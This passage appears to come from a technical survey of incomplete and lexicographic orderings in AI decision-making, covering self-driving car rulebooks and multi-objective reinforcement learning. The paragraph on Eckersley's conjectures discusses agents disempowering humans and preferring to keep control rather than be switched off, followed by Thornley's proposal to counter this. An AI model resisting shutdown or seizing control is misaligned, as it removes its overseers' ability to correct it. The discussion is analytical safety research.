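- Some very happy population is at least as good as any population of barely worthwhile lives. If Happy is such a population, it is at least as good as Equal at 3.

In a complete ranking, the first three conditions put Equal at 3 above Happy, which contradicts the fourth. Learning a complete ranking from people would not help, because their answers to pairwise questions would contain the same conflict. Some philosophers reject one of the conditions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while there is so little agreement on which condition to reject.

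Eckersley's alternative is to leave some pairs unranked. He proves that the cycle needs at least two such gaps, because if only one comparison were missing, transitivity would settle it. For example, Happy could be incomparable with both Mixed and Equal at 3. The condition about adding people only requires that Mixed not be worse than Happy, so the gap between those two fully satisfies it. The other gap weakens one of the four conditions without contradicting it, since Happy is no longer ranked at least as good as Equal at 3 but isn't ranked worse either.

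That may be the best available result, but it makes an agent vulnerable to the money pump, which Eckersley doesn't discuss. Happy must also be incomparable with Equal at 2, since ranking them either way would force a ranking of one of the two pairs that were left incomparable. In the money pump, Equal at 3 is A-plus, Happy is B and Equal at 2 is A. An agent could move from Equal at 3 to Happy and then to Equal at 2, which leaves everyone in the large population worse off than at the start.

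Eckersley lists several things an agent torn between options might do, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and treating the options as equally good. The replies to the money pump help distinguish these responses. An agent that chooses at random can still be money-pumped unless it remembers what it gave up. Treating Happy as equal to both large populations would imply that those two are equal to each other, which contradicts the third condition. Doing nothing prevents the loss only if there is a harmless status quo, and a hospital has none when it must allocate its doctors' time. Asking for supervision is safer if the supervisors can see the earlier decisions.

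Eckersley also considers objectives that express uncertainty as a probability, such as 70% that one outcome is better and 30% that the other is. He proves that if $n$ conditions form a cycle, at least one of them is violated with probability at least $1/n$. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one of the conditions, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. With the four conditions above, at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

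Probabilities give an undecided agent more information, but they can bring back the voting cycle. Suppose the agent with three plans thinks the orders for speed, safety and accuracy are each one-third likely to be the correct overall order. Then A is better than B with probability two-thirds, and so are B than C and C than A. Each claim fails with probability one-third, which is exactly Eckersley's minimum for three conditions. One rule he suggests is to take the action most likely to be best, and to ask for supervision if its margin over the next is too small. If the agent compares all three plans at once, they tie and it asks. If the plans are offered one at a time, each new plan can be better than the current one with probability two-thirds, so the agent may cycle through the plans without asking.

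Faced with the same kind of conflict, Eckersley keeps transitivity and gives up some comparisons, while the outranking method ELECTRE I can keep every comparison and accept a cycle. For an AI system that acts repeatedly, his choice seems better, because the remedies for gaps have smaller drawbacks than the remedies for cycles. His treatment of Arrow's theorem is less careful. He sets it aside for AI partly because he takes it to depend on voters having an incentive to be honest, but Arrow's conditions include no such incentive. It is also unclear whether AI systems escape the other constraint he mentions, the lack of a common scale, when their objectives are as different as safety and helpfulness.

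The paper ends with two conjectures, offered without proof. Eckersley expects powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives to disempower others in almost all cases. He expects agents with uncertain objectives not to do so unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could cover the case that worries people most, because humans who can switch an agent off threaten nearly anything it might want to achieve. An agent with incomplete preferences might not rank curing diseases against protecting forests, but it could still prefer keeping control to giving it up, because more computing power and less human interference could help with both goals.

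Thornley's proposal avoids this difficulty by specifying that outcomes should be incomparable if they differ in when the agent is shut down. A developer who adopts a partial order for safety reasons would similarly have to work out which pairs of outcomes should be incomparable, and then check that the agent's rule for choosing between them doesn't in effect rank them.

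## Self-driving cars and partly ordered rules

A self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses its path, has a fraction of a second to pick one trajectory from many, with no time to ask a supervisor. Even so, engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, chose to specify their cars' behaviour with an order that can leave trajectories unranked relative to each other. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) call this kind of specification a rulebook in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They built on robotics research into finding the trajectory that breaks a list of rules least. They cite nothing on outranking, so any likeness to ELECTRE is in how the methods work.

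### Rules and their priorities

A rule scores every trajectory by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A trajectory here includes the movements of everyone on the scene as well as the car's own. Censi and colleagues advise against rules that record only whether a violation happened. If a speed-limit rule gave every speeding car a score of 1, a car that had to exceed a 45 km/h limit for a moment would have no reason to slow down again. They suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, and perhaps by how much. For collisions with people, they measure the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. A rulebook never forbids a trajectory outright, because the car has to take the least bad option even when every option is terrible.

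A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder that states their priorities. One rule may have priority over another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable. Write $r(x)$ for the violation of rule $r$ by trajectory $x$, and $r' > r$ if $r'$ has priority over $r$. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

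In other words, $x$ may do worse than $y$ on a rule only if it does better on some rule with higher priority.

Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is transitive. Suppose $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ as $z$, but $x$ does worse than $z$ on some rule. Among that rule and those above it in priority, choose a topmost rule on which the three trajectories don't all have the same score. On the chosen rule, $x$ can't do worse than $y$, because it would then have to do better than $y$ on a higher rule, and all three have the same score on every higher rule. For the same reason, $y$ can't do worse than $z$. Since the three scores aren't all the same, $x$ must do better than $z$. The chosen rule therefore can't be the original one, where $x$ does worse than $z$, so it has higher priority, as the definition requires.

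A concordance relation can contain a cycle, as it did for the three plans judged on speed, safety and accuracy. A rulebook that leaves those three rules unranked avoids the cycle but makes all three plans incomparable. To rank the plans, someone has to rank the rules, and putting safety first gives the order B, C, A.

### Four ways past an obstacle

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car encounters an obstacle in its lane and can take one of four trajectories. For simplicity, three of the rules give scores of only 0 or 1.

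| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage has priority over lane keeping and clearance, which both have priority over path length. The rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance.

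All the other trajectories beat a, because they get past the obstacle. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But b is incomparable with both c and d, since it passes too close to the obstacle while they leave the lane. Its shorter path doesn't make it better than they are, because path length ranks below both the clearance rule and the lane rule.

If the developer gives lane keeping priority over clearance, the order becomes b, c, d, a, while the opposite priority gives c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues tried both in planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed a stationary vehicle too closely when lane keeping came first, but crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance came first.

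### Completing the order

Developers can extend a rulebook with three operations, each of which preserves every strict preference it already implies:

- Priority refinement adds a priority between two rules, as with lane keeping and clearance.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their violations with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

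Augmentation adds a rule at the bottom, where it can only break exact ties and cannot resolve conflicts between higher rules. A new rule inserted higher could reverse existing preferences. This is a limitation because Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook to which each country adds local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. A country would presumably want that rule to have priority over passenger comfort, and the guarantee that existing preferences are preserved wouldn't cover it.

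Aggregating rules reintroduces the weighted sum. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues summed a penalty for changing lanes too close to a junction and a weighted penalty for turning, and the planned path depended on the weight. Equal rank alone does not reintroduce the weighted sum, so if lane keeping and clearance had equal rank but stayed separate, b and c would still be incomparable.

Developers who only add priorities end up with a lexicographic order, in line with Fishburn's theorem.

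Censi and colleagues describe completing the order as a standard step in their process. Developers resolve the ambiguities "until a total order is obtained", and the planner uses that order. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that an option that is best under the completed order is also optimal under the original, meaning that no available option beats it. A planner that keeps to one completed order also avoids the money pump.

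### Does a partial order only postpone the choice?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that methods with incomplete orderings "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". Commensuration means putting different values on a common scale. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri denies that values such as liberty and equality have one. A system may keep a list of undominated options, but it has to pick one when it acts. Spizzirri thinks it can do so only through a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision each time, which isn't practical at scale.

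A car that uses a rulebook generally acts on a complete order of the rules, so someone must have ranked lane keeping against clearance before the car meets an obstacle. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, rule out incomparability by requiring that any two rules be either ranked one above the other or treated as equal. A longer version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), keeps that requirement and adds a method for cars that can sense only their immediate surroundings.

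Spizzirri's list leaves out a priority that developers state openly in advance, which nuTonomy used. A priority doesn't require deciding how much of one goal is worth how much of another, but it is still a strong judgement. If clearance comes first, no improvement in lane keeping can justify any loss of clearance. Someone who doubts that a correct weight exists has little reason to find a strict priority more acceptable than a weight.

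Postponing the choice can still be useful, because it affects who chooses and within what limits. Four trajectories can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, and the partial rulebook allows only three of them, all of which put trajectory a last. A regulator could publish that rulebook and let each manufacturer complete it. Censi and colleagues favour this division. They want regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and would leave the rest to manufacturers as "implementation details".

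This works if the regulator leaves open only matters on which it has no view. Censi and colleagues describe incomparability as freedom over details "that we do not care about". But *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of incomparable rules that people do care about, the safety of property and the safety of animals. If a regulator leaves that pair unranked because the choice is too hard, engineers will have to rank it, perhaps without telling anyone. With a published rulebook, the regulator at least knows which priorities the manufacturer must have added and can ask to see them.

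An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how the priority between rules can change which vehicle a car hits. They gave the planner false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. One was coming the wrong way down the car's own lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. When one rule covered all collisions, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault had priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

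### When a tiny violation decides

A rulebook has no votes and no thresholds for the size of a difference, so the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs violations of the rules below it, however many or large. If the developer with three AI assistants put safety at the top of a rulebook, Y would rank above X even if its safety lead were a tenth of a point instead of five points. In ELECTRE I, the safety veto applies only to leads above four points, and it stops X from outranking Y without putting Y above X.

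Xiao and colleagues simulated driving with a method that looks for a trajectory satisfying all eight of their rules. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-priority group of rules and works upwards until it finds one. Violation scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers also used the method to grade trajectories they had drawn by hand, failing any for which it found a better one.

In the first scenario, the car met a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. No trajectory satisfied every rule, because the required clearances grow with speed. The method had the car drive below the minimum speed, with a violation score of 0.539. A hand-drawn trajectory broke only the same rule, but it failed because its violation score was higher, at 0.682.

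The third scenario gave a more questionable result.

| Rule, highest priority first | Hand-drawn trajectory | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance from moving vehicles | 0.01 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Minimum speed | 0 | 0.742 |

The hand-drawn trajectory failed because of a clearance violation of 0.01. The replacement removed it at the cost of driving far too slowly.

In the same scenario, the researchers departed from their own priority order. The method first had the car stop behind the parked vehicle, which broke only the minimum-speed rule. The researchers thought this might be undesirable, so they relaxed the lane-keeping rule as well. The car then kept moving and left its lane slightly, with a lane-keeping score of 0.058. Lane keeping had priority over minimum speed, so they had accepted a small violation of a higher rule to do better on a lower one, which their order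 rules out. Xiao and colleagues also warn that failing trajectories over tiny differences might produce too many failures, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, as later ELECTRE methods do, but that can bring back cycles. For example, cycles can arise if clearance has priority over lane keeping and the planner ignores differences in clearance of up to 10 cm.

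| Trajectory | Short of the required clearance | Over the lane boundary |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 cm | 60 cm |
| Q | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| R | 20 cm | 0 cm |

Q beats P and R beats Q, because in each pair the winner stays closer to the lane and the difference in clearance is too small to count. But P beats R, because P's clearance is 20 cm greater, which is enough to count.

### Acceptable levels of risk

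In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2019 paper, published risk-aware rulebooks, which avoid this cycle by applying the threshold to each trajectory separately. If a shortfall of up to 10 cm is acceptable, P and Q both count as fully compliant and R exceeds the limit by 10 cm. The order is then Q, P, R, which is transitive because each trajectory still has a single number for each rule. The threshold is a fixed standard, like a profile in ELECTRE TRI, but a trajectory 1 mm over the limit still ranks below one that meets it.

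The main purpose of risk-aware rulebooks is to handle uncertainty. The 2019 definition compares known outcomes, but a planner doesn't know whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Wongpiromsarn therefore replaces each violation with

$$r_{\text{risk}}(x) = \max\{\rho_r(x) - \gamma_r,\; 0\}$$

where $\rho_r(x)$ is the risk of violating rule $r$ and $\gamma_r$ is the acceptable level. The developer can measure risk by the average violation, the worst case or the average over the worst few per cent of cases, and can choose differently for each rule.

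In a worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision takes priority over lane keeping, which takes priority over both traffic flow and comfort.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Other violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | none |
| Brake gently | 1% | slows traffic slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | stops traffic, uncomfortable |
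| Move over by one metre | 0 | leaves the lane |

Gentle braking makes a collision more likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep going. Otherwise it should move over if a one-metre departure from the lane is acceptable, and brake hard if it isn't. Gentle braking can also rank first if the developer considers only the worst case and accepts an impact at 13 metres per second but not at 15.

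Any of the four manoeuvres can therefore come first under the same priorities. A regulator that fixed the priorities but not the thresholds would leave the most important decision to the manufacturer. Leaving traffic flow and comfort unranked makes no difference here, because no manoeuvre does better than another on one and worse on the other.

Wongpiromsarn's September 2026 paper turns risk-aware rulebooks into a search algorithm and tests it on a simulated car merging between two vehicles on a highway. The car's priorities were to avoid a collision, avoid making the vehicle behind brake hard, keep a three-second gap and drive comfortably. Some rules had equal rank, so Wongpiromsarn first merged them to complete the order. Risk was the average violation in the worst 5% or 10% of 200 simulated cases, some with drivers who didn't react to the merging car.

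The search started from a smooth trajectory that ignored the other vehicles. It exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 m/s² and the comfort threshold by 0.6. Within 22 milliseconds, the algorithm found a trajectory that met every threshold except comfort, which it exceeded by 0.40. The algorithm had 50 milliseconds in total and made about 370 requests for risk estimates. The timing excludes the simulations behind those estimates, so the test doesn't show that a complete system could run this fast. The three-second rule's threshold allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of cases, so a one-second gap could satisfy it.

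### Comparing priorities with people's judgements

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules. Because these allow more than 10^35 possible orders, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. They compared the ranking with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios, leaving out progress and comfort because of gaps in the data.

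The ranking agreed with people's overall preference on 80.9% of pairs, although the researchers designed it without these data. A machine-learning model trained on the data reached 82.3%, and the median annotator about 84%. Strict priorities therefore predicted people's judgements almost as well as a trained model, even though they ignore the size of violations of lower rules whenever the two options differ on a higher one.

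However, no single order suited every scenario. In one, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to give them more room, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, though some gain was guaranteed because the researchers chose each order by how well it fitted the same judgements. Still, the pedestrian case suggests that a priority fixed in advance will sometimes be wrong for the situation.

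The wording of a rule also affects the results. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell to 79%.

### Use on real roads

Censi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they used rulebooks on the self-driving cars they were developing. Their production code for cars that could drive themselves within a limited area had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. These would include rare rules, such as not scaring farm animals.

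The rulebooks paper states that its description does not necessarily represent current or future products of nuTonomy, Aptiv or their partners. Its examples illustrate the approach and are not the exact specification, and it omits most of the testing that safety-critical rules require. It gives no accident or performance figures from the road, so it can't show whether rulebooks made the cars safer. The experiments from 2021 and September 2026 used simulations.

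Other companies' cars face the same conflicts. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. These incidents show which rule each car broke, but not whether it used ranked rules, a weighted sum or a learned model to decide.

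## Reinforcement learning with ranked objectives

A car's planner compares trajectories it has already generated. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to find a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation it might meet. There are usually far too many policies to list, so the priorities have to guide the search itself.

### Policies as vectors

With several objectives, the agent receives one reward per objective after each action. The expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$ is

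$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $R_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each policy therefore has a vector of returns instead of a single score. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the set of policies that no other policy dominates the Pareto front.

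Suppose an agent has three possible policies:

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Bold | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

None of them dominates another. With a weight of $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on helpfulness, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so Balanced never has the highest total. A developer who wanted at least 3 on both objectives would choose Balanced, but could not get it by adjusting the weights. This is because the achievable set is not convex, and Balanced lies below the straight line between the other two.

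This gap disappears if the agent may choose at random. It can toss a coin at the start to choose between Cautious and Bold, which gives an expected return of 5 on each objective, better than Balanced on both. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, prove that in finite problems where no state can recur, mixtures of deterministic policies reach every achievable vector of expected returns. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that a developer who accepts random policies needs only mixtures of deterministic policies that are each best under some set of weights.

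But the weighted sum still doesn't favor the mixture. With equal weights, Cautious, Bold and every mixture of them total 5. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) also points out that mixing never beats the best single policy under a weighted sum. The coin toss also scores 0 on safety half the time. If Balanced reliably scores 4, a developer might reasonably prefer it to a policy that is safe only on average.

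### What one reward can express

Perhaps a cleverer single reward could do what a weighted sum can't. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that it usually can't, if the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. They proved that if any such reward ranks all policies in the order a developer wants, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. This rules out four natural ways of ranking policies, except in special cases:

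| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first objective, using the next only to break ties | No two objectives really differ, apart from some being exact opposites |
| Max-min | By the lowest of their returns | The same objective is always lowest |
| Threshold count | By how many thresholds they reach | Every policy reaches the same thresholds |
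| Constraint | By the second objective, once the first reaches a threshold | The objectives are equivalent, or the threshold separates no policies |

Suppose safety ranks lexicographically above helpfulness, and one policy returns 5 on safety and 0 on helpfulness while another returns 4.99 and 10. The lexicographic order prefers the first policy, but a weighted sum does so only if a point of safety is worth more than 1,000 points of helpfulness. By mixing policies, the agent can shrink the safety gap to 0.001 or 0.0001, so no finite weight is large enough for every pair.

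The theorem requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that if the developer only needs one particular policy to come first, a suitable reward exists whenever that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They think the full ranking matters more because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare imperfect ones. This is a good reason, but the theorem is still a weaker objection to weighted sums than it first appears, because in a finite problem a large enough weight on safety puts a lexicographically best policy first.

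Weights can also help with max-min. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the highest achievable minimum return equals the best weighted total under the least favourable weights. In the example, the best total is 10 times the larger weight, so it is lowest at equal weights, where it is 5. The coin toss achieves a minimum return of 5. However, the right weights depend on which policies are possible, which the developer seldom knows before training.

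The theorem also doesn't rule out the earlier reward that drops to zero when an answer is too unsafe, because that reward is computed for each answer separately, while the four rules apply to a policy's average returns. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses the word "lexicographic" for a reward that trains a language model to propose research ideas, but this reward can favor an idea that passes fewer primary checks. An idea that passes at least four of the five primary checks earns one point for each primary check it passes. Any other idea also earns one point for each of the four secondary checks it passes. An idea that passes three primary checks and all four secondary checks therefore scores 7, while one that passes all five primary checks scores 5.

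### Objectives with different discount rates

Even adding up the objectives can fail if they discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so each day of delay halves its value. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

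| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But each day it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this is a general problem. The theorem assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and that preferences about future actions stay the same when the time to act comes. It also assumes that the combination ranks two options equally whenever every objective does, and that every objective has some influence. No Markovian way of combining the rewards meets all these conditions if the objectives can have any discount rates, but a weighted sum does if the rates are equal.

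Letting the reward depend on the past avoids this problem and takes one extra parameter per objective. By the first day's valuation, play on the second day is worth 0.25 and work is worth 0.27, so an agent that keeps using that valuation will start work on time. This approach may be harder to justify when the objectives belong to different people, because the most patient person's objective gains influence as time passes.

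### Meeting thresholds in order

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes when someone should want a lexicographic order. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This violates the continuity axiom, which says that if one option lies between two others in value, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without this axiom, utilities become vectors compared lexicographically. The paper extends his result to agents that act repeatedly, and shows that a single catastrophic outcome requires only two numbers, the first of which represents safety.

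An agent with a ranked reward still has complete preferences, so the ranking limits compensation without allowing incomparability. An agent that ranks avoiding catastrophe above helpfulness would give up any amount of helpfulness to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. If nearly every action carries some risk, helpfulness will seldom affect its choices.

Thresholds address this by treating all sufficiently good returns on an objective as equal, much as risk-aware rulebooks do for cars. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which goes back to work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári in 1998, works as follows:

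1. For each available action, the agent estimates the return on every objective.
2. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the first objective reaches the threshold. If there are none, it keeps the best.
3. It does the same with the next objective, using only the actions that are left.
4. The last objective has no threshold, so the agent takes the best remaining action.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses this procedure to make agents follow social norms, but warns that the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

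A more basic problem is that the agent may never finish its task. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) demonstrates this with a small maze. The first objective is to reach the goal, and the second is to avoid penalty tiles. The direct route takes two moves but crosses a penalty tile, so the agent should take the four-move detour that avoids it.

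Suppose the goal is worth 1 and each move of delay reduces that by 10%. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729. With a threshold above 0.729, the agent can't take the detour. With a threshold of 0.729 or less it can, but it may stop just before the goal. Walking into a wall there is worth 0.9, because the agent could still reach the goal on the next move. That meets the threshold and avoids the penalty tiles, so the agent has no reason to prefer finishing. Like the agent that puts off work, it can keep wasting moves because each estimate assumes it will behave well afterwards.

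Another version keeps every action whose value is within a fixed distance, or slack, of the best. Here the detour requires a slack of at least 0.171, but finishing reliably requires a slack below 0.1. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that the two requirements are compatible only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and developers usually set it close to 1. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also uses a small slack, in a planner that knows how its environment works. Even with a small slack, an agent that uses all of it at each of 50 steps could lose 50 times that amount.

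### Changing the policy directly

Tercan and Prabhu address this problem by adjusting the policy's parameters directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. For each objective, their algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction of change that would improve that objective fastest. It follows the gradient of the highest-priority objective still below its threshold, after removing any part that would harm an objective ranked above it.

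For a helpfulness gradient $g$ and a safety gradient $a$, the basic correction is

$$d = g - \frac{\min(g \cdot a,\, 0)}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

If $a = (1,0)$ and $g = (-1,2)$, following $g$ would reduce safety. The correction gives $d = (0,2)$, which improves helpfulness and, for a very small step, leaves safety unchanged. Real steps are larger and can still reduce safety, so Tercan and Prabhu tilt the direction slightly further towards safety. If no direction is acceptable, the algorithm stops. They prove that the algorithm protects the higher objectives when steps are small and the objectives have a smooth, single-peaked shape, which they generally don't have with neural networks.

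With the repair, the agent could solve the mazes, but not reliably. When avoiding penalties was ranked first, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy with a 90% success rate. When reaching the goal was ranked first, 4 of 10 did. In a harder test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a branching tree, with six nutrients as objectives. The older algorithm and the basic correction without the tilt both failed. The new method succeeded, but only with a suitable tilt.

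Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, tried to remove the need for thresholds. Their algorithm searches for the update direction closest to a lower-priority objective's gradient among those that harm no higher-priority objective. It works on a random number of the top objectives at each update to avoid getting stuck. They tested it on a flat map where an agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. It completed every task, while Tercan and Prabhu's method and another from 2022 did not. With one goal, the older methods scored higher on reaching it but failed to avoid the obstacle.

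Qiu and colleagues blame some of the 2024 method's failures on the difficulty of setting thresholds, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Dropping the thresholds also has a drawback, because by default the new method doesn't let the agent give up any of a higher-ranked objective, even if it already has plenty.

### Priorities in a language model

In October 2026, Jang, Campos and Qi, researchers at the AI company Cohere, applied ranked objectives to a language model with about 30 billion parameters. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, they describe the hierarchy as "non-compensatory", because being concise can't make up for an answer being incorrect. They first trained specialist models, each good at one or more of the objectives. The main model then answered mathematics problems, and the method checked each answer against the objectives in order of priority.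 The specialist for the first objective an answer failed became the main model's teacher for that answer. A correction like the one above removed any part of the teaching that opposed higher-priority specialists.

The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement the main model kept when it had four teachers. The scale runs from 0% for the untrained model to 100% for the best specialist on each objective.

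| Objective, highest priority first | Full method | Without the correction | Teachers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91% | 54% | −54% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 70% | −2% |
| Checking its work | −7% | −18% | −40% |
| Efficient reasoning | −2% | 4% | 54% |
| Conciseness | 28% | 40% | 76% |

The priorities clearly affected what the model learned. The best results from other methods were 57% for correct answers and 64% for correct reasoning. However, the specialists had raised accuracy by only about four percentage points, so the difference between 91% and 54% is about one and a half points of accuracy. The 91% and 54% figures each have a standard error of 13 to 15 points, and the four-teacher results come from a single training run.

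With equal weights, a weighted sum shortened answers from about 16,300 tokens to 6,200 but lowered accuracy from 71% to 56%. Giving correctness 25 times as much weight raised accuracy back to 70% and kept most of the reduction in length, but someone had to find those weights.

Jang and colleagues call their method a local heuristic and don't claim that it finds the lexicographically best policy. They also warn that later teachers may rarely be used, since an answer reaches them only after passing every earlier check. An answer fails the conciseness check if it scores below the average for its group, so the same answer can get a different teacher depending on the other answers in the group.

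### Aiming for a region

All these agents still maximise something once they have met the higher objectives. Dima and colleagues instead give the agent a target region and require only an outcome within that region. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy a total of ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. It gains nothing by doing better than the target requires, so it has less reason to take extreme actions that exploit a badly specified goal.

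Their algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of states and no way to return to an earlier one. With two measures, it first finds three reference policies whose expected results form a triangle around a point in the target region. With $d$ measures, it needs $d+1$ policies. At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. It picks one action freely, perhaps at random or because it seems safe.
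2. It picks other actions that lead towards each of the reference policies.
3. It gives each of these actions its own target, which the agent can still reach after taking it.
4. It chooses among the actions with probabilities that keep the average result inside the original region.

Suppose the target is an average of 5 on a single measure. If the free action leads to an average of 8 and a balancing action to 2, the agent takes each half the time. After every action, it updates the target for the rest of the task.

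Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result falls within the region if the reference policies can reach some part of it. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and the time per step grows polynomially with the number of measures. They could not prove a limit on the time needed to find the reference policies, but in tests on random environments the number of attempts needed was roughly proportional to the number of measures.

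The guarantee covers only averages, so an agent that should buy ten apples could buy none half the time and twenty the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce this variation. Their results for a version that learns without a model are preliminary and use only one measure.

A target region resembles a profile in ELECTRE TRI, since each is a fixed standard for judging an option. The developer can shape the region to allow trade-offs between measures, as with the shopping budget, or rule them out by setting a separate minimum for each measure.

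### Why ELECTRE is hard to use in training

Kadziński and colleagues point out that every ELECTRE method starts by comparing all ordered pairs of options. For the five sites in Galway, that takes 20 comparisons. An agent with four actions in each of 20 states already has over a trillion deterministic policies, so it can't compare every pair.

The agent could compare its current policy only with small variations on it, and switch whenever a variation outranks it. But outranking relations can contain cycles and incomparable options, which *A stochastic method for exploiting outranking relations in multicriteria choice problems* (Dias and Rocha, 2022) describes as a difficulty even with a fixed list of options. A cycle could keep the agent switching forever, and incomparable variations would give it no reason to switch.

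Majority votes also don't add up over time as rewards do. Suppose two policies differ as follows on three equally weighted criteria, with positive numbers favouring the first policy:

| | Speed | Safety | Accuracy | Majority favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the task | +1 | +1 | −5 | First policy |
| Second half | −5 | +1 | +1 | First policy |
| Whole task | −4 | +2 | −4 | Second policy |

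The first policy wins each half but loses overall. Many learning algorithms compute an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. They can't do this with votes, so an outranking result for the whole task gives little guidance about individual actions.

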